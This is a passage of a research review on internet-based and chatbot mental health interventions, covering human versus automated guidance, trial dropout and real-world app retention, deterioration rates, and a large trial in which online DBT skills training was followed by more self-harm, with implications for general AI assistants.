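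The advantage of human support is smaller when the comparison is a programme with automated messages. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, a trial of a course for loneliness, cites a pooled effect of 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) favouring human over automated guidance. If 37% of people responded with automated messages, an effect of this size would mean about 41% responded with human guidance, or one extra responder for every 24 people.

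Individual trials are often too small to detect a difference of that size, so a null result is weak evidence that none exists. They are more useful for showing how support changes behaviour. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, students guided by a human completed more sessions and took more of the optional modules than those guided by a computer, but the two groups' symptoms did not differ clearly. Either the additional sessions helped too little to measure, or the students did them without getting much from them.

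People don't always use the support they are offered. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided...*, a trial of a stress-management app for students, only 60.5% of the guided group used the chat with their coach. Most of those chats were about organisational or technical matters, and the guided version worked no better than the unguided one. Similarly, most of the phone calls in REEACT went unanswered.

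Support can add little even when people want it. Therapists in *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET) for patients with persistent physical symptoms* sent each guided participant about 16 messages, averaging 244 words, and participants often replied. But the guided group submitted only slightly more homework than the unguided group, an average of 7.5 assignments compared with 6.8, and the difference could be due to chance. Most people in this trial did the work anyway, which left little room for guidance to improve completion.

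Helpers may not need clinical training. *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* compared support from therapists and research assistants and found no clear difference on most outcomes or in adherence. The trial was too small to rule out modest differences, and participants completed far more of the therapists' phone calls. An older review of depression courses, which *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites, found completion rates of 72% with a therapist, 65% with administrative support and 26% with no support. These rates come from different trials, but they suggest that completion depends more on having a helper than on the helper's qualifications.

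Human contact before a course starts complicates all these comparisons. Many trials include an interview to check eligibility, so even the unguided group has spoken to someone. In another meta-analysis of depression courses, cited in the loneliness trial, the effect was 0.57 with human contact before and during treatment and 0.48 with contact only before it, though the two intervals overlap heavily. An initial interview might provide some of the benefit of guidance. If so, trials that include one could underestimate what people lose when they have no human contact at all, as when someone in distress opens ChatGPT.

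### Why a person might make a difference

The best-known explanation is accountability. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) argues that people keep using a programme when they expect to explain their progress to someone they see as trustworthy, benevolent and expert. The coach and the user agree beforehand what the user will do, and the coach later checks whether they did it. Feeling personally connected to the coach strengthens the effect. People who are already highly motivated should need less of this support.

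Under the model, more monitoring isn't always better. Mohr and colleagues argue that a coach should hold people accountable for things they control, such as completing an exercise, and not for feeling less depressed. They also warn that people may resist monitoring that feels controlling, and that people given a target of three logins a week may log in three times and do little else. They drew the model mostly from research on organisations, motivation and communication, and presented its parts as hypotheses to test.

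A guide could also help by correcting mistakes. Someone doing cognitive restructuring may write a harsh judgement of themselves as though it were a fact, and someone planning activities may choose ones that are too difficult. A website lesson can warn about these errors but may not detect when a particular user makes them. Or the guide could notice that a user is getting worse and arrange other help, which might prevent harm without changing the average score.

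These explanations lead to different predictions. If accountability matters, lay helpers should do about as well as clinicians, people should complete more of the course, and a human should outperform an automated reminder. If correction matters, guidance on the content should help more than encouragement alone, and more expert helpers should get better results. If noticing risk matters, fewer people should deteriorate in guided groups than in unguided ones.

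Accountability fits the evidence best, but it mainly explains why people complete a course. Human support has a clearer effect on how much people do than on how they feel, and helpers without clinical training seem to achieve much of that effect. The students with human guides did more sessions but didn't clearly improve more. So accountability may help people finish a course, but that doesn't explain the benefit to severely depressed people.

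Few trials have directly tested whether human support works by making people feel accountable. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* measured whether people who received coaching calls felt more accountable. They reported feeling slightly more accountable, but the difference could have been due to chance, and many participants didn't answer the questionnaire. People without a coach also felt fairly accountable, which the researchers suggest may have come from the website's weekly self-monitoring, tailored feedback and human tone, or from being in a study.

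Correction has less support, because guidance on content had no measurable effect in the component analysis. But that analysis recorded only whether a trial offered guidance, not how good the guidance was, and its margin of error was large. The pattern by severity could also fit correction, since severe depression makes it harder to concentrate and plan.

The trials are far too small to show whether human support helps in noticing risk, and they exclude many of the people most at risk. In the trial on persistent physical symptoms, symptoms rose by half in eight people in the unguided group and five in the guided group, out of about 77 in each. That difference could easily be due to chance.

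### What an assistant's own conversation could supply

A trial from October 2026 comes closest to testing whether AI can replace the guide. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 263 adults a nine-week course or a place on a waiting list. Four groups received weekly feedback on their homework. OpenAI's models drafted the feedback for two of these groups, and a psychologist reviewed it. Psychologists or psychology students wrote the feedback for the other two. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the other. A fifth group took the course without feedback.

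This design separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of believing that a person is reading the work. If accountability to a person matters, participants who believed a human was responding should have improved more, whoever wrote the messages, but the belief should make no difference if only correction matters.

Social anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 68, ended 1.2 points higher with AI feedback than with human feedback, but the interval ran from 3.6 points lower to 5.9 higher. The trial therefore couldn't rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, the limit the researchers had set beforehand for accepting AI feedback as no worse. What people were told about the source of the feedback made no detectable difference either, with an interval of about five points in each direction.

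The trial was a weak test of accountability for two reasons. It stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 55% of those receiving feedback completed the final questionnaire. Many participants also doubted what they had been told about the source of the feedback. Those told it was human rated it 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

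People who received feedback did no better than those who took the course alone. The difference was about one point in favour of the unguided group, with a wide interval. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little from comparing two kinds of feedback unless feedback helps. AI feedback could match human feedback simply because neither has an effect.

An assistant could still plausibly do part of a guide's work. It can explain an exercise, respond to a user's own example and suggest an easier step, at any hour. The psychologist who reviewed the AI feedback didn't change any of the messages, which suggests that a language model can write acceptable comments on structured homework. An assistant can also offer encouragement, and in the pooled trials automated encouragement was nearly as effective as human guidance. In the component analysis, believing one is receiving treatment,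 together with factors common to all therapies, lowered scores by 1.4 points. A sympathetic conversation might produce some of that benefit.

Users may feel a bond with the software. In *Anna vs. Judith*, people formed a working relationship with AI therapists early on, but by the end of treatment they had not improved clearly more than people on a waiting list.

One argument against applying Hlynsson and colleagues' trial to general assistants is that its AI commented on homework from nine CBT modules, which gave it something specific to correct. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad week has usually done no CBT exercise, so there is no homework to comment on and no next lesson to encourage them to start. An assistant could set an exercise, but the user would have to want one and come back to discuss it.

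Accountability is even harder for an assistant to supply. It can ask whether the user went for the walk they planned, but usually only after the user has opened the conversation. A user who gives up can stop writing without explaining why to anyone. This lack of social pressure may make it easier for some people to admit failure to software, but it would also make it easier to quit. People also expected less from AI. Before Hlynsson and colleagues assigned participants to groups, 74% rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback, and only 14% with AI feedback.

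An assistant therefore seems best able to supply correction and least able to supply accountability. There is little evidence that correction helps, and more that accountability does, so the results of unguided programmes are a better starting point for predicting an assistant's effects than those of guided ones, especially for severely depressed users. This is different for someone who asks an assistant for help with a course they already have or with homework from a therapist. The assistant would then be doing much the same job as the AI in Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, and a therapist who had set homework would still ask about it.

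## Dropout in trials and in everyday use of apps

In trials of mental health apps and chatbots, roughly a fifth to just over a quarter of participants leave before the final questionnaire. Outside trials people stop much sooner, and only about 3% of those who install a typical mental health app open it 30 days later. Dropout affects how far to trust the trial results, and everyday use shows how much of a tool's benefit people are likely to get without a researcher involved.

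### How many people leave trials

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials of chatbots. Of the people given a chatbot, 21.8% left before the questionnaire at the end of treatment (16.7% to 27.4%). The rate was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Most of the chatbots followed scripts, and about a third of the trials tested versions of Deprexis, an online programme written as a simulated dialogue. A newer review of 29 trials, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026), found almost the same average, 22%.

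Estimates for apps vary more. Liu, Torous and colleagues pooled 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety and found dropout rates of 18.6% after treatment and 28.4% at later follow-up, according to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025). *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, which covers 169 trials and 41,807 people, puts dropout after treatment at 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. Earlier reviews of digital interventions, cited by Jabir and colleagues, estimated dropout at between 24.1% and 47.8% after adjusting for unpublished trials.

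These differences arise partly because dropout varies so much between trials that an average depends heavily on which ones a review includes. Thirteen of the 41 chatbot trials lost 10% or less of their chatbot group, while six lost more than half. The way people enrol may also matter. Dropout averaged 15.0% in chatbot trials that let people enrol in person and 28.4% in those that enrolled everyone remotely, though these trials also differed in other ways. Jabir and colleagues found signs that small, short trials with high dropout had gone unpublished, so their average for short trials may be too low.

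These rates aren't unusual for mental health treatment. Liu and colleagues compare theirs with about 17% in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy and 15% to 30% in drug trials.

It is hard to predict who will drop out. Ten of the chatbot trials checked whether dropout was related to characteristics such as age, sex, education or employment. Only one found a link, with younger people more likely to leave. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to drop out in two of six short trials and in none of the six longer ones. Many of these trials were small, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

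Participants can stay in a trial without using the tool much. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, 92% of participants opened the app at least once, but only 62% completed the minimum the trial asked for. The 62% may be too high. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), only a quarter of the trials reported this figure, and trials with low use may have been less likely to do so. In the CBT chatbot trials, participants used the chatbot on an average of about 13 days in four weeks, and the share who completed the programme ranged from 2.8% to 94%.

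### How missing answers can inflate an effect

A small example shows how far uneven dropout can bias a result. Suppose researchers give an app that has no effect to 100 people and compare them with 100 controls. In each group, half the people improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9 without help and the other half don't change, so the true average improvement is 3 points in both. Now suppose people leave at the rates found in the 169 app trials, with controls leaving for reasons unrelated to their mood and app users leaving because they don't feel better.

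| | App group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 |
| People who leave | 28, none of them improved | 24, half of them improved |
| People who answer at the end | 72, of whom 50 improved | 76, of whom 38 improved |
| Average improvement among those who answer | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |

The useless app now appears to be 1.2 points better than nothing. With the standard deviation of 5.4 points from the pooled internet CBT trials, that is an effect size of 0.22, not far below the 0.28 found for apps. This is an extreme case, and if a quarter of the people who left the app group had improved, the false effect would be 0.11.

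Counting everyone with missing results as not improved wouldn't solve the problem. The measured improvement rate would be 50% in the app group and 38% in the control group, although the true rate is 50% in both.

Dropout can also make an app look less helpful than it is, because some people stop using it when they feel better and see no reason to fill in another questionnaire.

Dropout seems most uneven in trials that use a waiting list as the control, probably because people on the list have to stay in the trial to get the treatment. In short chatbot trials, the odds of dropping out were 1.52 times as high with the chatbot as on a waiting list. When controls received another activity, the odds were about the same in both groups. Comparisons with waiting lists also show the largest effects, and some of the extra effect could come from missing answers.

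Some researchers make the problem worse by excluding people who did answer. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* describes a study in which Suganuma and colleagues gave a chatbot to 559 people. Of these, 132 dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 236 who had not completed at least 15 days, which left 191 people, about a third of the original group. In the comparison group, 263 of 2,109 people remained, about an eighth. Such a result can't show what would happen to everyone who starts using a chatbot, because it covers only people who kept using one.

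Of the 29 trials in the 2026 review of CBT chatbots, 16 analysed only the people who completed the study, which can bias their results. RESiLIENT and REEACT are less exposed to this bias, because nearly everyone in RESiLIENT answered and REEACT's results held up under opposite assumptions about the people who left.

### Use outside trials

*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) studied 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional wellbeing, each with at least 10,000 installs. The data came from a commercial panel that records how people use their phones, rather than from the developers. For 59 of the apps, the data covered people's use for 30 days after installation.

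In the median app, 69.4% of people who opened it on the day they installed it opened it again the next day, 3.9% opened it on day 15, and 3.3% opened it on day 30. Most of the decline came in the first ten days.

These figures count only people who opened the app on day 30 itself, so they usually miss someone who used it once a week, and fewer than 97% may have quit by then. If everyone who still used the app opened it once a week, 3.3% on a given day would mean that about 23% were still using it. The true share for a typical app is probably between 3.3% and 23%. Developers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, reported that 41.6% of users continued after one month and 19.4% after six, but they may have counted use differently.

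Low retention also doesn't always mean an app has failed. Median retention on day 30 was 6.1% for apps that track mood or symptoms, 4.7% for meditation apps, and zero for breathing apps. Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may stop opening a breathing app once they have learned the exercise. That would fit RESiLIENT, where the benefits lasted for months after participants had almost stopped using the app. But people can hardly learn a full set of CBT skills in two or three days, so this explanation works better for simple techniques. Many of the people who left may also only have been curious, since installing a free app takes almost no effort.

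MoodGYM provides the clearest evidence that completion rates differ between trials and everyday use, because the programme was the same in both settings. In the trial that Eysenbach discussed, 22.5% of users completed all the modules. On the open website, fewer than 1% did, according to research that Baumel and colleagues cite.

Part of the gap arises because people who join a trial have already shown some persistence by answering an advertisement, reading a consent form and filling in questionnaires. Trials also encourage use through contact with staff, regular assessments and sometimes payment. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, 78.5% of trials included some human contact, even though fewer than a third of the apps came with professional guidance.

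People don't always start using an app when a health service recommends it. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that 12 of 30 people offered a chatbot during a mental health referral never used it. The sample is tiny, but the paper cites a meta-analysis in which an average of 41% of participants didn't download apps for depression.

The average benefit per person who installs an app is therefore probably well below the trial estimate of 0.28, though how far below is unclear. People who stop after a day presumably gain little, but nobody has shown that benefit rises in proportion to use.

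### Do generative chatbots hold people's attention longer?

Repetitive, scripted conversation is one plausible reason people leave older chatbots. Baumel and colleagues' sample included two of these, Woebot and Wysa, whose usage didn't stand out from that of other apps. *User experience and safety of generative AI-based mental health chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and Vigo, 2026) suggests that language models could do better because they adapt their replies to the individual.

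So far, personal replies don't seem to have solved the dropout problem. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies from 11 countries, found that users were generally satisfied but engagement commonly declined over time. The review attributes this to limited interactivity and to users losing trust after the chatbot gave replies that were wrong or didn't fit their situation. Most of the chatbots were at an early stage of development, so better models may make fewer such mistakes, but they may not help someone who simply loses interest.

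The most detailed usage records are in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026), which analysed 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying subscribers to Mental. The app is aimed mainly at men, and its chatbot draws on CBT and other therapies. During the study, 30.6% of these subscribers had only one session, about 60% had four or fewer, and 25% had ten or more.

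That is much better retention than in the typical app that Baumel and colleagues studied, but the two groups aren't comparable. The analysis left out the roughly two-thirds of Mental's US users who had no paid subscription, and people who pay for an app have a reason to keep using it. But some subscribers joined shortly before the study ended and had little time to return, which makes retention look worse than it was.

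McAlister and colleagues also report that users returned after 92.6% of sessions. This figure is a poor guide to the typical user, because someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns to the count, while someone who quits after the first adds only one non-return. The quarter of subscribers with ten or more sessions must account for at least 78% of all sessions, so any sample of conversations from such a service will mostly show what its heaviest users do.

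### What carries over to general assistants

The steep early fall in app use may not apply to general assistants. People who lose interest in a depression app have no other reason to open it, but someone who talks to ChatGPT about a break-up may return the next morning for help with a spreadsheet, and could talk to it again if they feel low. Figures on how many people keep using ChatGPT therefore can't show how many keep using it for emotional support.

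Easy access could still lead to sporadic use. Among Mental's subscribers who returned at least once, the average gap between sessions was 12.8 days. McAlister and colleagues think this may mean that people come back when they feel a need. At that pace, a person would have about four conversations in six weeks, whereas participants in Kuta's trial were asked to have nine in three weeks. Someone who uses an assistant only on bad days may get some relief each time without practising anything in between.

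Sporadic use would matter less for a skill the user might learn in one or two conversations and then apply alone, such as a breathing exercise, than for behavioural activation. In behavioural activation, an assistant can suggest the first activity, but the user has to return for help adjusting the plan.

At the other extreme, some people use an app very heavily. Subscribers to Mental averaged 11.8 sessions, with a standard deviation of 42.5, so a small group must have used it far more than everyone else. Trials of courses can't show what happens to such people, because a course ends after a fixed number of lessons, while a person can keep talking to an assistant indefinitely.

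McAlister and colleagues caution that frequent return, which can look like success to an app developer, could reflect overreliance on the chatbot or heavier use by more distressed people. Users returned after about 88% of the sessions to which they gave the lowest rating. Most of those ratings may have come from committed users having one bad session, but the figure shows that people can return after a conversation they disliked.

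There are no comparable retention figures for emotional support from general assistants. The companies that run them could produce some from their own records. They would need to measure from a user's first conversation about distress, rather than from when the user opened an account, and count how many people had another such conversation in, say, the second, fourth and twelfth weeks. Counting over whole weeks would include occasional users whom a single-day count misses. The companies should also report how unevenly use is spread, including the hours of use among the heaviest 1% of users.

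If only a few per cent of people returned in the fourth week, most emotional support from assistants would consist of isolated conversations, and six-week trials would be a poor guide to its benefits. The trials would be more relevant if a third returned. Another useful measure would be how often users later reported trying an exercise the assistant had suggested, since that is the closest equivalent to completing a lesson.

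Researchers can't tell from usage records alone whether people stopped because they felt better or because they gave up. To find out, they would have to send a symptom questionnaire to a random sample of everyone who started, including those who stopped, and get answers from nearly all of them. Otherwise the missing answers could bias the result, as they do in trials.

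## Worsening and adverse events in trials

In pooled trials, 3% to 6% of people using an internet course got worse, compared with 8% to 17% of people in the control groups. But when researchers offered online skills training to thousands of people with suicidal thoughts, more of them harmed themselves than people receiving usual care. Most trials could not have detected such an effect because they were too small, excluded people at high risk, or hardly recorded harm.

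### How many people get worse

Few people deteriorate, so a single trial gives little information about deterioration. If 3% of the treated group and 8% of controls get worse, a trial with 100 people in each group will have three and eight cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three teams therefore pooled individual participants' records from many trials and counted everyone whose symptoms rose by more than measurement error could explain.

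*Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) covered 18 trials of guided programmes for adults with depression. Most of the programmes taught CBT, and most of the controls were on waiting lists. People given a programme were 0.47 times as likely to deteriorate as controls (0.29 to 0.75).

Karyotaki and colleagues did the same for 13 trials of unguided courses and found that people given a course had 0.62 times the odds of deteriorating (0.46 to 0.83) compared with people not given one. When they counted a rise of even one point in symptom scores, 26.2% of people got worse with a course and 35.3% without one.

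In 2017 Rozental and colleagues pooled 29 trials of internet CBT for a range of conditions, not just depression. Controls, mainly on waiting lists, had about three times the treated patients' odds of deteriorating.

| Treatment | People | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated in control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided programmes for depression | 2,079 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Unguided internet CBT for depression | 3,805 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
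| Internet CBT for various conditions | 2,866 | 5.8% | 17.4% |

The odds ratio also varied with the control condition. It was 0.76 (interval 0.51 to 1.13) in the four trials that compared an unguided course with usual care, and 0.51 in the other nine. That difference could be due to chance, but usual care is closer to the situation of someone who opens ChatGPT, so 0.76 is probably the better guide.

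Guided programmes may prevent more deterioration than unguided ones, since the guided trials' figures convert to an odds ratio for deterioration of about 0.42. But those trials also used waiting lists as controls more often, and the confidence intervals for guided and unguided programmes overlap, so this is weak evidence that guides help by noticing when someone is getting worse.

The lower deterioration rate may reflect a small average improvement rather than any special protection. If everyone offered an unguided course ended up slightly better off, fewer people would cross the threshold for deterioration. The conversion formula that Furukawa and Leucht tested for response also works roughly for deterioration. Starting from the 9.1% of controls who got worse, and using an effect of 0.27, it predicts that 5.4% of the course group would get worse, close to the observed 5.8%. By the same reasoning,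 an assistant that did not improve the average user's symptoms would not be expected to reduce deterioration.

Dropout makes the results for unguided courses less certain. In those trials, 28.4% of people in the course groups left before the final questionnaire, compared with 22% of controls. Karyotaki and colleagues estimated the missing scores but acknowledge that they would have missed deterioration if it was the reason people left.

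Among people who stayed, 6.1% of the course group and 9.1% of controls deteriorated. If controls who left did no worse than those who stayed, the courses' advantage would disappear only if about 17% of people who left the course groups had deteriorated, nearly three times the rate among those who stayed. That is possible, but if they did only somewhat worse than those who stayed, the advantage would shrink without disappearing.

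There is little evidence about longer-term deterioration. Only four of Ebert and colleagues' comparisons followed people for six months or more, and in those 6.0% of the treated group and 5.3% of controls had deteriorated. The interval for the treated group's relative risk includes both half the controls' risk and almost three times it.

### Who gets worse

Of the 12 characteristics that Ebert and colleagues examined, only education clearly changed the effect of guided programmes on deterioration. Among people with no more than a high school education, 10.2% deteriorated with a programme and 6.3% without one. Among people with more education, 3.7% deteriorated with a programme and 8.1% without one.

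The relative risk for less educated people is very uncertain, at 1.72 with an interval from 0.53 to 5.61. The difference between the two education groups is clearer, with a p-value of 0.03. But with 12 characteristics tested, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would have a p-value that low by luck.

Other analyses give mixed support. Rozental and colleagues found that people with a university degree were less likely to deteriorate, but only if they had received treatment. Karyotaki and colleagues found no effect of education in unguided courses, but only ten of their trials had data on education, and those trials included only about 260 people in the lowest education group.

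Ebert and colleagues suggest that many courses require advanced reading skills, so people who can't follow the material may lose confidence and hope. If that explanation is right, a general assistant might pose less of this risk, because users can ask it to explain an exercise in simpler words. But people with less education may also have lower incomes, poorer health and less support, and simpler wording would not help with those problems.

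Keeping less educated people away from these programmes on this evidence would be a mistake. In the same trials, they were about as likely to benefit as everyone else. Ebert and colleagues calculate that, even if the higher deterioration rate is real, about nine extra people in this group improved for each extra person who deteriorated.

Neither pooled analysis of depression courses found that severe depression changed a course's effect on deterioration. In Rozental and colleagues' analysis, people with more severe symptoms at the start were less likely to deteriorate, whether or not they received treatment. That doesn't mean they were safer, because symptoms can ease without treatment and people who start near the top of a questionnaire's scale have little room to score worse.

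People who completed more of an unguided course were not less likely to deteriorate. This gives some reassurance that the lessons weren't making many people worse, though people who felt worse may have stopped early.

### Why fewer people getting worse doesn't rule out harm

A trial can show how many people got worse in each group, but not what would have happened to the same person in the other group. A course could therefore protect some people and harm others while lowering the overall rate. The table shows three ways in which the results for unguided courses could arise among 1,000 people:

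| | No one harmed | Some harmed | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have got worse, but the course prevented it | 33 | 53 | 91 |
| Would have got worse either way | 58 | 38 | 0 |
| Got worse because of the course | 0 | 20 | 58 |
| **Total who got worse with the course** | **58** | **58** | **58** |
| **Total who would have got worse without it** | **91** | **91** | **91** |

The scenario in the last column is far-fetched, because the course would have to save everyone who was going to get worse and harm dozens of people who weren't. The one in the middle column is harder to dismiss, and Ebert and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. A person may apply a technique wrongly with nobody to correct it, or find the exercises overwhelming and conclude that they are beyond help. Others may spend months on a course that is too weak for them before looking for better treatment.

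Researchers could detect such harm if it mainly affected a group they had recorded, such as people with little education, but not if it depended on something nobody measured, such as whether a person had anyone to talk to after a distressing exercise.

Deterioration rates also leave out any harm that doesn't raise a symptom score within a few weeks. For example, a user might feel less depressed while putting off treatment for an eating disorder. The lower overall rate is still good evidence for deciding whether to offer a course to the average person with depression, but it is much weaker evidence that a tool is safe for everyone who might use it.

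### A trial that found more self-harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*. Dialectical behaviour therapy combines individual and group sessions, and in earlier trials it reduced repeated self-harm among people who had volunteered for treatment. The 2022 trial tested whether a much less intensive online version would help if health services offered it to everyone at risk.

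Researchers searched the records of four US health systems for adult outpatients who had filled in the PHQ-9 and reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days in the past two weeks. Between 2015 and 2018, they randomly assigned 18,882 of these patients to one of three groups. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes this assignment as automatic and made before anyone gave consent. The researchers did not contact the usual-care group. They invited the other two groups to a programme, which patients could decline, so the trial tested the effect of *offering* a programme.

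Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, describe the two programmes. The skills training used short videos to teach four DBT skills:

- mindfulness
- mindfulness of current emotion, in which people observe a feeling as it happens
- opposite action, in which they act against the urge that an emotion brings
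- paced breathing.

In one programme, a coach sent people an encouraging message after each visit to the website and reminders if they stayed away. In the other, care management, staff regularly assessed each person's suicide risk, mostly through online messages, and recommended follow-up care. Both programmes lasted up to a year and supplemented the care people already had.

The researchers then used medical and death records to find out who had harmed themselves within 18 months:

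| | Care management | Skills training | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,230 | 6,227 | 6,187 |
| People who harmed themselves | 172 | 206 | 162 |
| Share of the group | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) | |
| Ever used the programme | 31% | 39% | |
| Used it beyond nine months | 17% | 2% | |

The hazard ratio means that self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate in the skills training group than under usual care. About one extra person harmed themselves for every 145 offered the training. If the training affected only those who used it, the figure would be one for every 56 users. Across all three groups, 45 people died by self-harm.

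Chance is one possible explanation, because the interval for skills training only just excludes no effect and the result is less clear under other definitions of self-harm. For self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). When the researchers added injuries and poisonings that might have been self-harm, it was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41).

Another possibility is that the programme changed what was recorded. People in contact with a coach might be more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed planned the two extra analyses partly to check this. The hazard ratio of 1.34 for severe injuries counts against this explanation, although it is imprecise, because people with severe injuries usually go to hospital regardless. The hazard ratio of 1.17 under the broader definition fits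 the explanation better, because that definition depends less on whether anyone recorded the person's intent. But it also includes accidents, which would dilute a real effect.

The programme could also have done harm by disappointing people. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports that risk was higher among people who used either programme only briefly. The researchers suggested that the limited help may have left some of them more discouraged. This is plausible, but people who tried a programme once and left may already have been at higher risk. The usual care group had no equivalent people to compare them with, because nobody in it was offered a programme.

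The problem may instead be what the training left out. The Mental Elf criticises the choice to teach four skills separately from the rest of DBT and without in-person contact. That could explain why the training didn't help, but it doesn't as easily explain why people would do worse than if they had received nothing extra, unless poor help discourages people from seeking more. The trial showed no sign of that, since all three groups used other mental health services to a similar extent.

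The invitation itself seems an unlikely cause, because the care management group received similar invitations and had a rate of self-harm close to that of usual care. Simon and Shortreed also found no clear sign that the effect of skills training differed by site, diagnosis or frequency of suicidal thoughts.

The trial is good evidence that the skills training didn't prevent self-harm and moderate evidence that it caused some. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes Simon's narrower reading that low-intensity versions of these treatments have no benefit over usual care when services offer them to this broad population, and that efforts to identify and address suicide risk should continue.

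This matters for general assistants because the participants resembled the suicidal users whom most other trials exclude. An assistant could easily suggest paced breathing or mindfulness to such a person, who might feel just as let down. But people approach an assistant by choice, and it can respond to what they write, whereas the training gave everyone the same videos. *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, notes that everyone in the trial had access to specialist mental health care, which many users of assistants lack. A weak tool might do these users more good, because they have nothing else, or more harm, because nobody would step in if it failed.

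The trial had to be large to detect the difference. With 150 people in each group, about five would have harmed themselves in the skills training group and four under usual care, a gap too small to notice.

### How poorly trials record harm

Even in a large trial, researchers can detect harm only if they look for it. For *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023) searched a trial registry for completed trials that had published both a protocol and main results. Of the 23 they found, 16 mentioned adverse events somewhere, but only six reported any in their main results. Seven reported that none had occurred, and two described adverse events as "not applicable".

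The trials also defined adverse events in different ways. Some used a symptom checklist, some looked mainly for deaths and life-threatening events, and one counted deterioration on its main questionnaire. Gómez Bergin and colleagues also found trials that reported no adverse events but listed reasons for dropout that would have counted as adverse events in other trials.

Six of the 12 trials with remote or no human support mentioned adverse events, compared with nine of the 11 with more direct support. Harm is therefore harder to detect in the trials that most resemble a person using an assistant alone.

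More recent studies are no better, at least among young people. In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026) examined 37 studies of self-help tools published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events and eight reported results, but only four did both. Three others implied that no harm had occurred without explaining how the researchers had checked. Some researchers may have monitored harm but left this out of their papers.

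When researchers ask participants about harms, they sometimes find ones that a symptom score would miss. In one study that Munir and colleagues describe, an app asked users to name three people who supported them, and one user reported feeling worse because they couldn't. An assistant could cause the same kind of distress by suggesting that a lonely person call a friend.

The largest collection of individual reports concerns people with psychosis. For *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis*, Allan, Ward and colleagues (2024) asked the researchers behind 169 studies for their records. They received data from only 34 studies, 16 of which had recorded no adverse events. The other 18 supplied 593 reports, most often of worsening psychosis or admission to a psychiatric ward. The researchers who ran those studies had judged 29 (4.9%) to be related to the tool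 or to taking part in the trial. One person needed hospital treatment after feeling overwhelmed by the software.

The 4.9% is probably too low. For 329 of the 593 reports, the records contained no judgement on whether the event was related, and 274 of those came from a single study. Related events make up 11% of the remaining 264. Researchers who shared their data may also have had less to hide, or kept better records, than those who didn't.

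The number of related events recorded also depends on how carefully researchers look for them. A trial of EMPOWER, an app that helped people track early signs of relapse, had only 73 participants, but all 11 reported events were judged to be related to the app. Most involved mild distress, and Allan and colleagues suggest that rigorous monitoring may explain why they were detected. A trial with fewer reports may have tested a safer tool or monitored participants less carefully.

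A more serious weakness of judging events one at a time is that it can miss an excess of events that only a comparison with a control group would show. In the trial of DBT skills, 206 people in the training group harmed themselves, about 43 more than would have at the usual-care rate. A doctor reading all 206 records probably could not have identified those 43, because people with frequent suicidal thoughts often harm themselves without any training. Allan and colleagues could not make a comparison with control groups, because their data didn't show which events had occurred in them.

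Comparisons can also fail if they leave people out. An independent board checked the safety of the DBT trial three times a year, but an ethics committee barred the researchers from including the outcomes of people who had actively declined a programme. This excluded 13% of the skills training group and 22% of the care management group, but nobody in the usual care group, who had not been offered a programme. The last check, in 2019, showed a warning sign. When the researchers added the missing people, it fell below the agreed threshold, and the board let the trial continue. Simon and Shortreed now recommend including everyone in such checks.

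### What a trial with no events can rule out

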